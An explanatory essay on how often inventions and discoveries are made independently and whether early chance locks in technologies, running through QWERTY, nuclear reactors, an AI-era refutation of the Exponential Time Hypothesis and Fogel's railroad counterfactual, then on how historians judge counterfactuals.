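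The protein study has a nearly complete denominator, but structural biology is an unusual field. Everyone can see which proteins still lack a known structure, so teams don't have to think of the question themselves. Collisions could be rarer in fields where the hard part is noticing a good question.

Painter and colleagues studied the vocabulary of evolutionary medicine. Between 2007 and 2011, 3,488 new technical terms entered its literature and stayed in use, and for 5.6% of them, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high an estimate of independent invention, since the same author may have written more than one of the papers, and that 2–3% is plausible here too.

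The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an *interference* to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the period in which the disputes began, and gets a rate of 0.02%, even if every decision involved a true multiple.

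That can't include every case of simultaneous invention, because an inventor who gives up early, as Gray did in 1876, never reaches a decision. Inventors also face different incentives from scientists. Several scientific teams can share credit, as an article in INSEAD Knowledge points out, but the patent system doesn't allow this, so an inventor who is behind has less reason to finish.

Another way to use patent records gives a much higher number. Examiners reject applications that are too close to an existing patent, and about 14% of patents issued between 1999 and 2007 were grounds for rejecting a later application between 2008 and 2017. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of these rejections were serious enough to block the application, which implies that inventors reinvented at most 8% of patents over a decade. Some of those applicants may have been adapting an invention they already knew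 about. Other people who could have reinvented something probably searched the records first and didn't try.

### Why major inventions look different

The numbers are very different for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) looked for other inventors of each of the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Potter found that for 105 of them (55%), at least one other person had described a workable version, made a serious attempt, or succeeded. For 72 (38%), other people had succeeded or come close.

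The difference between 105 and 72 matters for claims about inevitability. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor-like device in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its transistor patent, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials available. Potter counts Lilienfeld's device as a multiple because the patent described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. That is a sensible test of whether someone else would have had the idea, but the smaller figure is a better guide to whether someone else would have made a transistor.

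Potter also tried to leave out copies. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber in Britain after working out how a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber had been treated, so his work is little evidence that rubber would have been vulcanised without Goodyear. Other cases were harder to judge. Werner von Siemens built an electric tram and had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's earlier work, but nobody knows whether he used it. Potter generally accepted that two efforts were independent if the literature described them that way. The 38% therefore depends on many small judgments and includes near-successes.

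Even so, 38% is more than ten times the rate for proteins. Clancy attributes the gap to more people looking for things they expect to matter. The best evidence comes from Hill and Stein, who predicted how many citations a protein's structure would earn. They used only what scientists could have known before starting work, so the predictions can't reflect fame that successful work gained later. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams, and the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

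Fame probably explains some of Potter's figure. Historians have spent over a century looking for the people who almost invented the light bulb, but nobody has done that for a minor improvement to a hinge. Potter says a sample of lesser inventions would be interesting but hard to study, because few people write about them.

People can also overlook an important idea because it doesn't look important yet. Clancy thinks these ideas are the fragile ones, since few people are working on them and nobody may take over if one person stops. Potter's list has a high overall rate of multiples even though it includes some of these ideas, such as electrical induction. But Potter didn't separate the inventions that looked important beforehand from those that didn't, and calls the result weak evidence at most.

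Among inventions that people wanted at the time, those that met a well-known need were the most likely to have several inventors. Rusting steel was an expensive nuisance, and seven people in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Between 1786 and 1831, inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper.

### How long would the next person take?

We want to know how long everyone else would have needed to make a discovery if the person who made it had never existed. Rates of simultaneous discovery don't measure this directly, but Clancy uses them to get a rough answer. If a project takes a year and carries a 2–3% risk that somebody else publishes first, then perhaps an abandoned idea has the same chance each year of being found by somebody else. The chance that it stays unfound for 20 years is then 67% at the lower rate (0.98^20) and 54% at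 the higher one. At 10% a year, which Clancy suggests as a possible figure for important ideas, it is 12%.

If projects take two years instead of one, the same collision rates imply a lower chance per year, which raises the 54–67% estimate to 74–82%. So most ordinary papers might have no replacement for decades, while a major result probably would have one. Clancy describes the trunk of human knowledge as robust, but not the positions of its branches and twigs.

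The 10% is illustrative, and the 2–3% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because people often avoid a problem when they hear that someone else is working on it, and one of them might have taken it up if the first person had never started. It could be too high if an idea is most likely to occur to people just after some new tool or result appears, and less likely once the field moves on.

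A mixture of easy and hard ideas also means that a long wait is a poor reason to think an invention is due. Suppose half of all ideas have a 10% yearly chance of being found and half have a 2% chance. An idea drawn at random starts with a 6% chance of being found in the coming year. If no one has found it after 20 years, it is probably one of the hard ones, and its chance for the next year has fallen to about 3%.

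The yearly chance of a discovery also depends on funding decisions. Merton criticised officials who wanted to save money by funding only one team for each problem. This might do no harm for routine problems, but Merton argued that cutting the number of teams working on a difficult problem could turn an almost certain discovery into one that nobody makes for a long time.

Another way to measure the wait is to work out when an invention first became possible and count the years until someone made it. In a study published in May 2026, Potter used an AI model to estimate these dates for 166 inventions. About 90% of them appeared within 50 years of when, by the model's estimate, they had become "straightforward" to make. The gaps became shorter after 1900.

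Although 50 years is a short time in the history of technology, a prediction that an invention will arrive within 50 years of becoming straightforward is of little use to an investor or a government, especially if nobody can say whether it is straightforward yet.

Hindsight could also have shortened the estimated gaps. A language model is trained on text that includes each invention's date and the inventor's own account of the last obstacle. It may therefore date feasibility to the arrival of the component that overcame that obstacle, though another design might have worked decades earlier without it. This is look-ahead bias, the use of later information in a judgment about an earlier time.

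The list's end date could account for part of the shrinking, after 1900, in the wait between an invention becoming feasible and being made. On a list of twentieth-century inventions, one that became feasible in 1800 could have waited 150 years, but one that became feasible in 1950 must have been made within 50. Faster communication and larger numbers of engineers are also good reasons to expect shorter waits, but measuring their effect would require allowing for the inventions that are still to come.

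The enabling step is easier to date in some cases from mathematics. Whitty describes "unlocking" ideas, after which several people reach the same result. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann set out a strategy for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Two mathematicians completed separate proofs 37 years later, in 1896. A 2005 breakthrough on the gaps between primes led to independent advances by Yitang Zhang and James Maynard eight years later, in 2013. Simultaneous success shows that a result had come within reach by then, but is little evidence of how long it had been within reach.

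Sometimes someone proves a result before anyone has a use for it. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem in group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry, and other mathematicians quickly began using it. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggests that mathematicians overlooked it for a century because it wasn't much use until they could classify the basic building blocks of finite groups.

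### What separated communities found

Two researchers who read the same journals are only partly independent, so a stronger test is to separate two communities and see whether they make the same discoveries.

The First World War disrupted the exchange of research between scientists on opposing sides for a few years. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They also compared the titles of scientific papers, translated into English, using a statistical method that groups related words into topics. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the closest German ones as to other American ones. During the war, papers from the two sides became less alike each year. This stopped once journals began to circulate again, but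 the two sides' papers did not become as similar as they had been before the war.

So when scientists lost contact, they moved on to different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. The war itself probably caused some of that, since governments on each side had their own shortages and weapons to worry about. Hacking's view that the questions scientists ask depend on history would predict this result. But titles show only what people studied, so we can't tell from them whether scientists would have reached the same answers to the same questions.

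The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran studied how American mathematicians were affected when the Soviet Union collapsed and Soviet mathematicians became free to travel and publish abroad. The two countries had developed different strengths. Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow that trained people such as Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did much less work in the areas these two led than the number of American mathematicians would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician was able to help because mathematicians in the Soviet Union had worked extensively on such problems.

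But the same two countries produced some multiples. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that satisfiability is at least as hard as any problem in a very large class known as NP. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Leonid Levin proved a roughly equivalent result in Moscow at about the same time. Whitty thinks that Jack Edmonds, who was working barely seventy miles from Cook, would or could have proved it too.

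It is hard to say which kind of case is more typical. Clancy proposes a good test, which is to check how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart. If important results attract more discoverers, many of these papers should have one. Until someone does this, the Soviet evidence consists of a few selected examples on each side. Some ideas also crossed the border all along.

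Japan in the early eighteenth century was more isolated. Takakazu Seki there and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both identified what we now call the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers. Their work was published posthumously, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. Two scholars who studied possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. The coincidence impressed them because the numbers are so specific and don't simply follow from a general trend in mathematics.

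The closeness of the dates is luck, though, since neither culture was responding to the other. Other mathematical results have recurred at much longer intervals. Johannes Kepler classified a family of regular tilings of the plane in 1619, and at least three people later did so again, among them an Italian entomologist in 1907. The many cases like this in mathematics aren't surprising, because anybody who asks which tilings are possible will get Kepler's answer if they make no mistakes, whereas a machine also needs materials, money and a use.

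The longest recorded separation between societies developing technology was between the Americas and the rest of the world, which had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years before 1492. People on both sides took up farming, built cities, worked metals and invented writing. The two histories look much the same at that broad level, but nobody in the Americas learned to smelt iron or used wheeled vehicles, although craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small animal figures that rolled on wheels.

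The figures suggest that people in Mexico had the idea of the wheel, but they had no oxen or horses to pull a cart. A cart is much less useful without an animal, particularly in mountains. An inevitabilist can say that the wheel wasn't really possible there yet, because a prerequisite was missing. That may be right, but then a basic technology depended on which large animals happened to live nearby. We also have only one such pair of continents to compare, so we can't tell how often a third would have had carts or iron.

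### Two AI systems and one conjecture

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of the problem that Cook and Levin studied, grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Computer scientists had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI released its result on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The result came with a computer-checked proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. By the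 usual definition, the refutation is a multiple, and the two discoveries were remarkably close in time.

It's less clear how independent the two systems were. They learned from much the same text, including the same papers on algorithms. The people who built them read the same research and compete for the same goals, much as Bell and Gray were both trying to invent a multiplex telegraph. The two systems would therefore be likely to succeed or fail on the same problems even if neither had seen the other's work.

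Suppose that two systems can each solve 10% of the open problems in some field. If their successes were independent, they would overlap on only about 1% of the problems. If they always solved the same problems, they would overlap on 10%, and we would learn nothing new from the second system's success.

Two refutations are still good evidence that a capable system that knew the existing literature could find the answer. They are weaker evidence that researchers with a different education, or an AI trained on different text, would have found it at the same time. Comparing the two proofs would help, since very different methods would suggest more independence. Knowing which problems each system had tried and failed to solve would help even more, but Merton lacked the same information about scientists.

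## Can early chance decide which technology wins?

By 1900 people had invented petrol, steam and electric cars, but only petrol took over. We can't use rates of independent invention to judge whether petrol had to win, because all three kinds already existed. We need to know what happens as people choose between rival designs.

A technology has *increasing returns* if it becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it. Manufacturers may make it more cheaply in large numbers, and engineers can fix faults that appear only in use. Users may also need equipment that works with other users' equipment. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway if more connecting lines use it. A research idea can get a similar advantage if it suits the computers already on sale. AI researchers call this the hardware lottery.

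Economists have long known that this makes winners hard to predict. Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start" (Santa Fe Institute, *W. Brian Arthur*), but he couldn't say which firm that would be.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in 1989. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B.

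Suppose that A is worth *a* to an R-type and B is worth *b*, where *a* is larger, and that each technology gains *r* in value for every earlier adopter. If *n*A people have already chosen A and *n*B have chosen B, an R-type will choose B when

*b* + *r* × *n*B > *a* + *r* × *n*A, which means *n*B − *n*A > (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

So R-types choose B over A once B's lead exceeds the preference gap divided by *r*. If A on its own is worth 20 to them, B is worth 10 and *r* is 2, the threshold is 10/2 = 5. When A has 3 adopters and B has 7, an R-type would get 26 from A and 24 from B, so still chooses A. If B has 9 adopters instead, it gives 28, and the R-type chooses B. S-types were choosing B anyway, so from then on everybody chooses B and its lead keeps growing. This is *lock-in*, a state in which an early lead makes it not worth switching to a rival, even a better one.

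Before lock-in, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. If S-types have an equally strong preference for B, either technology locks in when it gets 6 ahead. One of them is certain to lock in eventually, and each has a 50% chance of being the one. This takes 36 adopters on average, so in a market of a million people, the first few dozen would usually decide what everyone else used.

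The odds needn't be even. If S-types had a preference gap of 20, A would need a lead of 11 to win them over, while B would still need only 6 to win over the R-types. A's chance of winning would then be 6/17, or about 35%. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could work out these odds but couldn't predict which technology would win.

Arthur defines the "small events" that decide the winner as events outside the observer's knowledge, such as whose old machine happens to wear out first. These events don't have to be random in any deep sense. Someone who knew every replacement date could predict the winner. Martin calls this kind of unpredictability incompleteness contingency.

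The result depends on increasing returns. With constant returns, R-types always choose A, S-types always choose B, and the market ends up split about evenly. With diminishing returns, people move towards whichever technology is behind. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. The social scientist Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

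An inferior technology can also win without luck. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 plus 1 for each person who has already adopted it, while B is worth 8 plus 3 for each. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 people have chosen A, it is worth 110 to the next person. If they had all chosen B, it would be worth 308. A subsidy of just over 2 for the first buyer would have led everyone to choose B, but after 100 people have chosen A, the next buyer would need a subsidy of more than 102 to choose B.

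If a company owned B, it might have paid that subsidy itself and recovered the money later. Arthur's model leaves this out because nobody in it can own a technology or set its price. It also leaves out expectations. People may choose a technology just because they expect others to, which could make lock-in more likely. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption run out.

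### Shares that could settle anywhere

Even when rivals share a market, their shares can depend on chance. The *Pólya urn* is a standard example from probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour.

After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and any number of red ones from 1 to 99 is equally likely. But the share of red changes less and less as the urn fills, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. If 70 of the 100 balls are red, there is about a 95% chance that the share will eventually settle within nine percentage points of 70%. A reasonable forecast of the final share is therefore possible once the urn holds a hundred balls, though not at the start.

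Chance also matters less if the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with ten of each colour, there is about a 95% chance that the final share of red will be between 29% and 71%. By analogy, early luck should matter most in a market where few people have committed to a technology.

This is *path dependence*, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. Page distinguishes it from sensitivity to initial conditions, which Ben-Menahem used to define contingency. The urns could all start with the same contents and still end up different because of the draws.

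In the simple urn, both colours usually keep a substantial share. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David describes a version with stronger feedback. One colour's share is then certain to approach 100%, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

### Eight markets for the same songs

Each market in history ran only once, but experimenters can run the same market several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported two experiments, often called Music Lab, with a total of 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

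Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight groups called worlds, each with its own download counts starting from zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second experiment, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

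In both experiments, popular songs were more dominant in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. The songs that became popular also varied more from world to world than between groups of independent listeners. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Because every world had the same songs and randomly assigned listeners, knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this unpredictability.

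A song's quality, which the researchers measured by its popularity among the independent listeners, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Ruling out some of the losers would therefore have been easier than picking the winner.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later ran a similar market with 12,207 participants, but inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs tended to recover.

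These experiments are strong evidence that early choices can change which product wins, but weaker evidence about technology. A song doesn't sound better because a stranger downloaded it, and listeners could download several songs instead of choosing one. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. But a machine that doesn't work is easier to reject than a mediocre song.

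### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed it for an early typewriter whose typebars tended to jam. In David's account, Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction* reports doubts about this explanation. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and Remington's typewriter business had nearly gone bankrupt.

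Rival machines without typebars couldn't jam in the same way. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row. Those ten letters are enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard that employers owned, and employers wanted machines that typists could already use. Each new QWERTY typist or machine therefore made QWERTY more attractive to others. Typists found it hard to relearn a keyboard, but manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

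David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a later keyboard that August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in 1936 (Library of Congress, 2023). David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which its extra speed paid for a typist's retraining within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. The Navy study comparing typists on the two layouts was unreliable, and Dvorak himself apparently helped to oversee it, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. The study also measured the Dvorak typists' improvement from their first day to their last, but measured the QWERTY typists' improvement from the average of their first four days to the average of their last four, which made the QWERTY group's improvement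 look smaller.

In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US government. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists switching to Dvorak needed 100 hours of retraining to regain their old speed. Strong then gave a matched group extra training on QWERTY and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters have questioned Strong's impartiality too.

In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), the economist Neil Kay points out that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. Kay argues that even a small advantage should normally help a product win. But it might not justify retraining. A typist who spends 100 hours learning Dvorak and then works 5% faster needs another 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time. At 2.3%, the typist needs over 4,300 hours.

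Someone learning to type for the first time doesn't have to retrain. Computers have made it easy to change layouts, and the Apple IIc of 1984 had a switch for it. Yet few people learn Dvorak. They may want to be able to use other people's keyboards, but if Dvorak had a very large advantage, it would be surprising for so many people to ignore it.

In any case, buyers in the 1890s couldn't have chosen the Dvorak keyboard, because it didn't exist yet. Their alternative was something like Ideal, and we can't learn from tests of Dvorak whether Ideal was faster than QWERTY. Ideal's letters were sensibly arranged, but touch typing was so new that buyers had little evidence about which layout would suit it best. Liebowitz and Margolis also count QWERTY's success against early rivals as evidence that it was a reasonable design.

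QWERTY is still standard well over a century later. Kay finds that it was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have hoped for in 1873. A sensible choice therefore stayed in use after the problem it solved had gone, which Arthur considers the most common form of lock-in in practice. But chance played a part in Remington's survival and in which keyboard early touch typists learned. QWERTY is good evidence that early events can fix a lasting standard, but not that the standard will be much worse than the alternatives.

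### How submarines shaped nuclear power

The choice of nuclear reactor had higher stakes. Most power reactors are *light-water reactors*, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Other designs use gas as the coolant, or use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

The economist Robin Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors won largely because the US Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily. The Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines. Power stations have much more room, but by the time there was a civilian market, light water had a head start. Gas-cooled reactors had once seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, and Britain opened a gas-cooled power station at Calder Hall in 1956.

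Cowan writes that light water is considered inferior to other technologies. This is difficult to check, because the theory of increasing returns predicts that whichever design people build most will improve most. Comparing today's reactors would therefore favor light water. Comparing it with what the other designs might have become means relying on engineers' estimates, which can easily understate the problems of a reactor that nobody has built.

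Britain's experience is a reason for caution about such estimates. It stayed with gas cooling and began building an advanced gas-cooled reactor at Dungeness in 1965, but the station produced no electricity until 1983. This is evidence against gas being clearly better, but it isn't conclusive, because Britain built only a few of these stations and other countries might have improved the design if they had adopted it.

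Nobody in the mid-1950s could have known which design would produce the cheapest electricity after decades of development. It was reasonable for later buyers to choose the design with the most operating experience, even if another had more potential. Light water's lead lasted. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water around 1970, and long afterwards Nuclear Engineering International found that light water dominated both existing plants and those under construction. But Canada developed heavy-water reactors and kept using them, so a country willing to support its own industry could choose differently.

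The Navy had good reasons to choose light water, and might often choose it again if history were replayed from 1950, so "chance" is a slightly misleading word for what happened. The choice looks like an accident only to someone predicting the electricity market from generating costs alone. A forecaster in 1955 who also looked at military spending would have had a reason to bet on light water.

### A vast space with few good designs

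Keyboards and reactor coolants are the kind of detail that Clancy thinks a different history could easily change, unlike major technological paradigms.

The case for strong path dependence starts with the number of possible technologies. Inventors often make new technologies by combining old ones, and the number of combinations grows extremely fast. 100 components can form 4,950 pairs, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. People can try only a tiny fraction of these, and Clancy thinks they explore them somewhat haphazardly. If two civilisations each explored a random 1% of possible ideas, only about 1% of the ideas explored by one would also be explored by the other. Increasing returns would then narrow the choice further by favouring whichever ideas got an early lead.

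But a huge number of possibilities doesn't guarantee very different results. Arthur notes that 40 typewriter keys can be arranged in 40 factorial ways, or about 8 followed by 47 zeros. Another civilisation would almost certainly have a different keyboard, but its typists might be about as fast as ours.

Clancy argues that the role of chance is limited because useful designs may be rare and people don't search for them blindly. Suppose only 100 of a million possible designs work, and inventors have time to test 10,000. If they choose at random, they will find one working design on average, and different civilisations will usually find different ones. If scientific theory lets them correctly rule out 99% of the designs without building them, they can test all the rest and find all 100. Civilisations that understand the same natural regularities could therefore end up with the same main technologies,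 even if they learned those regularities in a different order.

The higher rates of independent invention for important ideas fit this view. So do the keyboard and the reactor, since people would still have had typewriters and nuclear power if a different design had won. But nobody has measured how much of the space is useful, and the conclusion depends on what counts as a major paradigm. If nuclear power is the paradigm, the choice of coolant is a detail. That choice still mattered at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a light-water reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. A gas-cooled reactor could not have failed in the same way.

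## How can historians judge what would have happened?

Cowan's claim that the US Navy put light-water reactors ahead implies that light water would not have dominated if the Navy had chosen differently. A statement like this, about what would have happened if something had been different, is a *counterfactual*. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000) argues in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that every causal claim in history depends on one. If *x* caused *y*, then *y* would not have happened without *x*, with everything else the same.

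Historians need some care in judging an inventor's effect when someone else would soon have invented the same thing. Bell caused the telephone of 1876 even if somebody else would have made one a few years later. Historians have to specify what would have changed without him, which may be only the date.

Many historians have rejected counterfactuals. Lebow quotes A. J. P. Taylor's rule that a historian "should never deal in speculation about what did not happen". The main objection is that nobody can rerun history to check such claims, so historians can make up whatever alternative suits them.

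But people who reject counterfactuals tend to use them anyway. E. H. Carr, another critic, held that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) observes that political scientists routinely judge causes by considering what would have happened without them. Economists also use counterfactuals. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* points out that a demand curve describes how much people would buy if the price were different.

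Lebow also replies that ordinary history is less certain than the objection assumes. He and Janice Gross Stein spent years in the archives of four countries studying Cold War crises, and still had no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. They had to infer those motives, much as they would have to infer what another leader would have done.

Evidence can also count against a counterfactual. After the Cuban missile crisis, former Kennedy officials argued that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer beforehand. Soviet evidence that came out in the Gorbachev years suggested instead that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop an open shipment.

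These replies work best for claims about short steps, such as what one leader would have decided next, and less well for claims about a whole economy over several decades.

### America without railroads

Until about 1960, hardly any economic historian doubted that railroads had been indispensable to American growth, according to a review by Lance Davis. Robert Fogel challenged this view in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He accepted that railroads had outcompeted canals. But railroads would have taken nearly all the traffic even if they had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, and in that case the country would have gained very little.

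Fogel therefore estimated the *social saving* of the railroads, meaning the extra cost of shipping the same goods between the same places in 1890 without them:

social saving = (cost per ton without railroads − cost per ton with railroads) × tons shipped

If railroads carried 100 million tons at $2 each, and other transport would have cost $3, the social saving would be $100 million.

Estimates of how much America saved by using railroads depend heavily on the assumed alternative. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, reports that the saving would have been over a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative. But America also had rivers and canals. For farm products shipped from the Midwest to the East and South, Fogel put the saving at only 0.6% of gross national product, the total value of a country's yearly output.

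Shorter trips were a bigger problem, since many farms were far from water. Fogel first estimated the loss on these trips at 2.8% of GNP. He then studied the terrain as a canal engineer would and worked out routes for 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth building without railroads. With these canals and better roads, the loss fell to about 1%. Fogel extended his results roughly to other freight, though not to passengers, and concluded that the total saving from railroads was at most 4.7% of GNP.

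Davis translates Fogel's finding into a delay of three months, with America reaching by 31 March 1890 the income per person it actually had on 1 January. That seems too short for the 4.7% figure, which would be about fourteen months of growth even if income per person had been growing by 4% a year, a fast rate. Either delay is still small for a technology that historians had thought indispensable.

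### Five tests

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. They had wars and leaders in mind, but their criteria also work for counterfactuals about railroads.

**A clearly specified change.** The historian should say exactly what changes, what follows from it and why. Fogel is clear about what he measures, but less clear about why his imaginary America has no railroads. Canal engineers would have had decades to improve their boats and locks if nobody had ever built a railroad, but only a year if Congress had banned railroads in 1889. Fogel adds 5,000 miles of new canals, as if the country had never had railroads, but assumes that shipping by water costs what it did in the real 1890.

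**Logical consistency.** The imagined change must not undermine the rest of the argument. Suppose someone argues that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Lebow points out that a president that hawkish might well have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb.

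Fogel also suggested that Americans without railroads would have had a strong reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have been able to build railroads. This is a good objection to the suggestion, but it has little effect on Fogel's 4.7% estimate, which he based on transport by boat and wagon.

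**Minimal rewriting of known history.** The sociologist Max Weber advised changing as little of the real history as possible, because people's behaviour becomes harder to predict the more we alter their circumstances. Long chains of events are also improbable, because every step has to happen. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and founds a new artistic style, which holds back romanticism and then nationalism, so that the world wars never happen. If the story needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 3% chance.

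Fogel's change is far from minimal. Nineteenth-century Americans had steam engines and iron, and it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped all of them from building railroads for sixty years. Lebow calls changes this implausible "miracle" counterfactuals, and thinks they can still be useful for evaluating a theory. Fogel's estimate is useful in this way because it measures how much the economy depended on railroads, even though the history it assumes could not easily have happened.

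**Fit with established theory and statistics.** Lebow doubts that this test is realistic for most of history, which has few established theories. Economists have more to work with, but Fogel's calculation still depends on some doubtful assumptions:

- People would have shipped just as much at the higher price. This makes the loss too large. Fogel later accepted the criticism, and calculated that a more realistic assumption would reduce his agricultural figure by 28%.
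- Canals could have carried much more traffic at the same cost per ton. Congestion might have raised the cost, while bigger boats might have lowered it.
- Cheap transport did not make other industries more efficient by letting them grow. Paul David thought that these gains could be ten times Fogel's figure, though he named no industries. Leunig suggests the retailer Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages and which needed fast, reliable delivery across the country.

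Fogel often chose assumptions that worked against his own conclusion, so he could call 4.7% a maximum. But that maximum covers only direct savings on freight, and the third assumption leaves out other gains.

Historians can also use statistics to judge whether a replacement cause was likely. The blog post *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* argues that if Lenin had died in early 1917, nobody else would have carried out a similar coup, because such coups are extremely rare and no other party seriously considered one. Fogel used the rates that shippers paid, which were well known. But those rates came from canals carrying their actual traffic, and he had to apply them to canals that would also carry the railroads' traffic.

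A good counterfactual should have implications that we can check against other evidence. If canals were a good substitute for railroads, the most valuable railroads should have been the ones that replaced wagons. Albert Fishlow's separate study of American railroads fits this. As Leunig reports, Fishlow found that the busy trunk lines, which often ran along routes that already had good canals, accounted for only 8% of the total social saving.

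Other evidence goes against Fogel. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) studies how changes in market access affected the value of farmland in different counties. It estimates that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64%, and that new canals would have prevented only 13% of this loss. Fogel thought a small extension of the canals could bring all the lost land back into use.

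Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, did something similar for manufacturing and found much larger gains than earlier studies. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, American productivity in 1890 would have been 25% lower without the expanded railroads, compared with about 3% in previous estimates.

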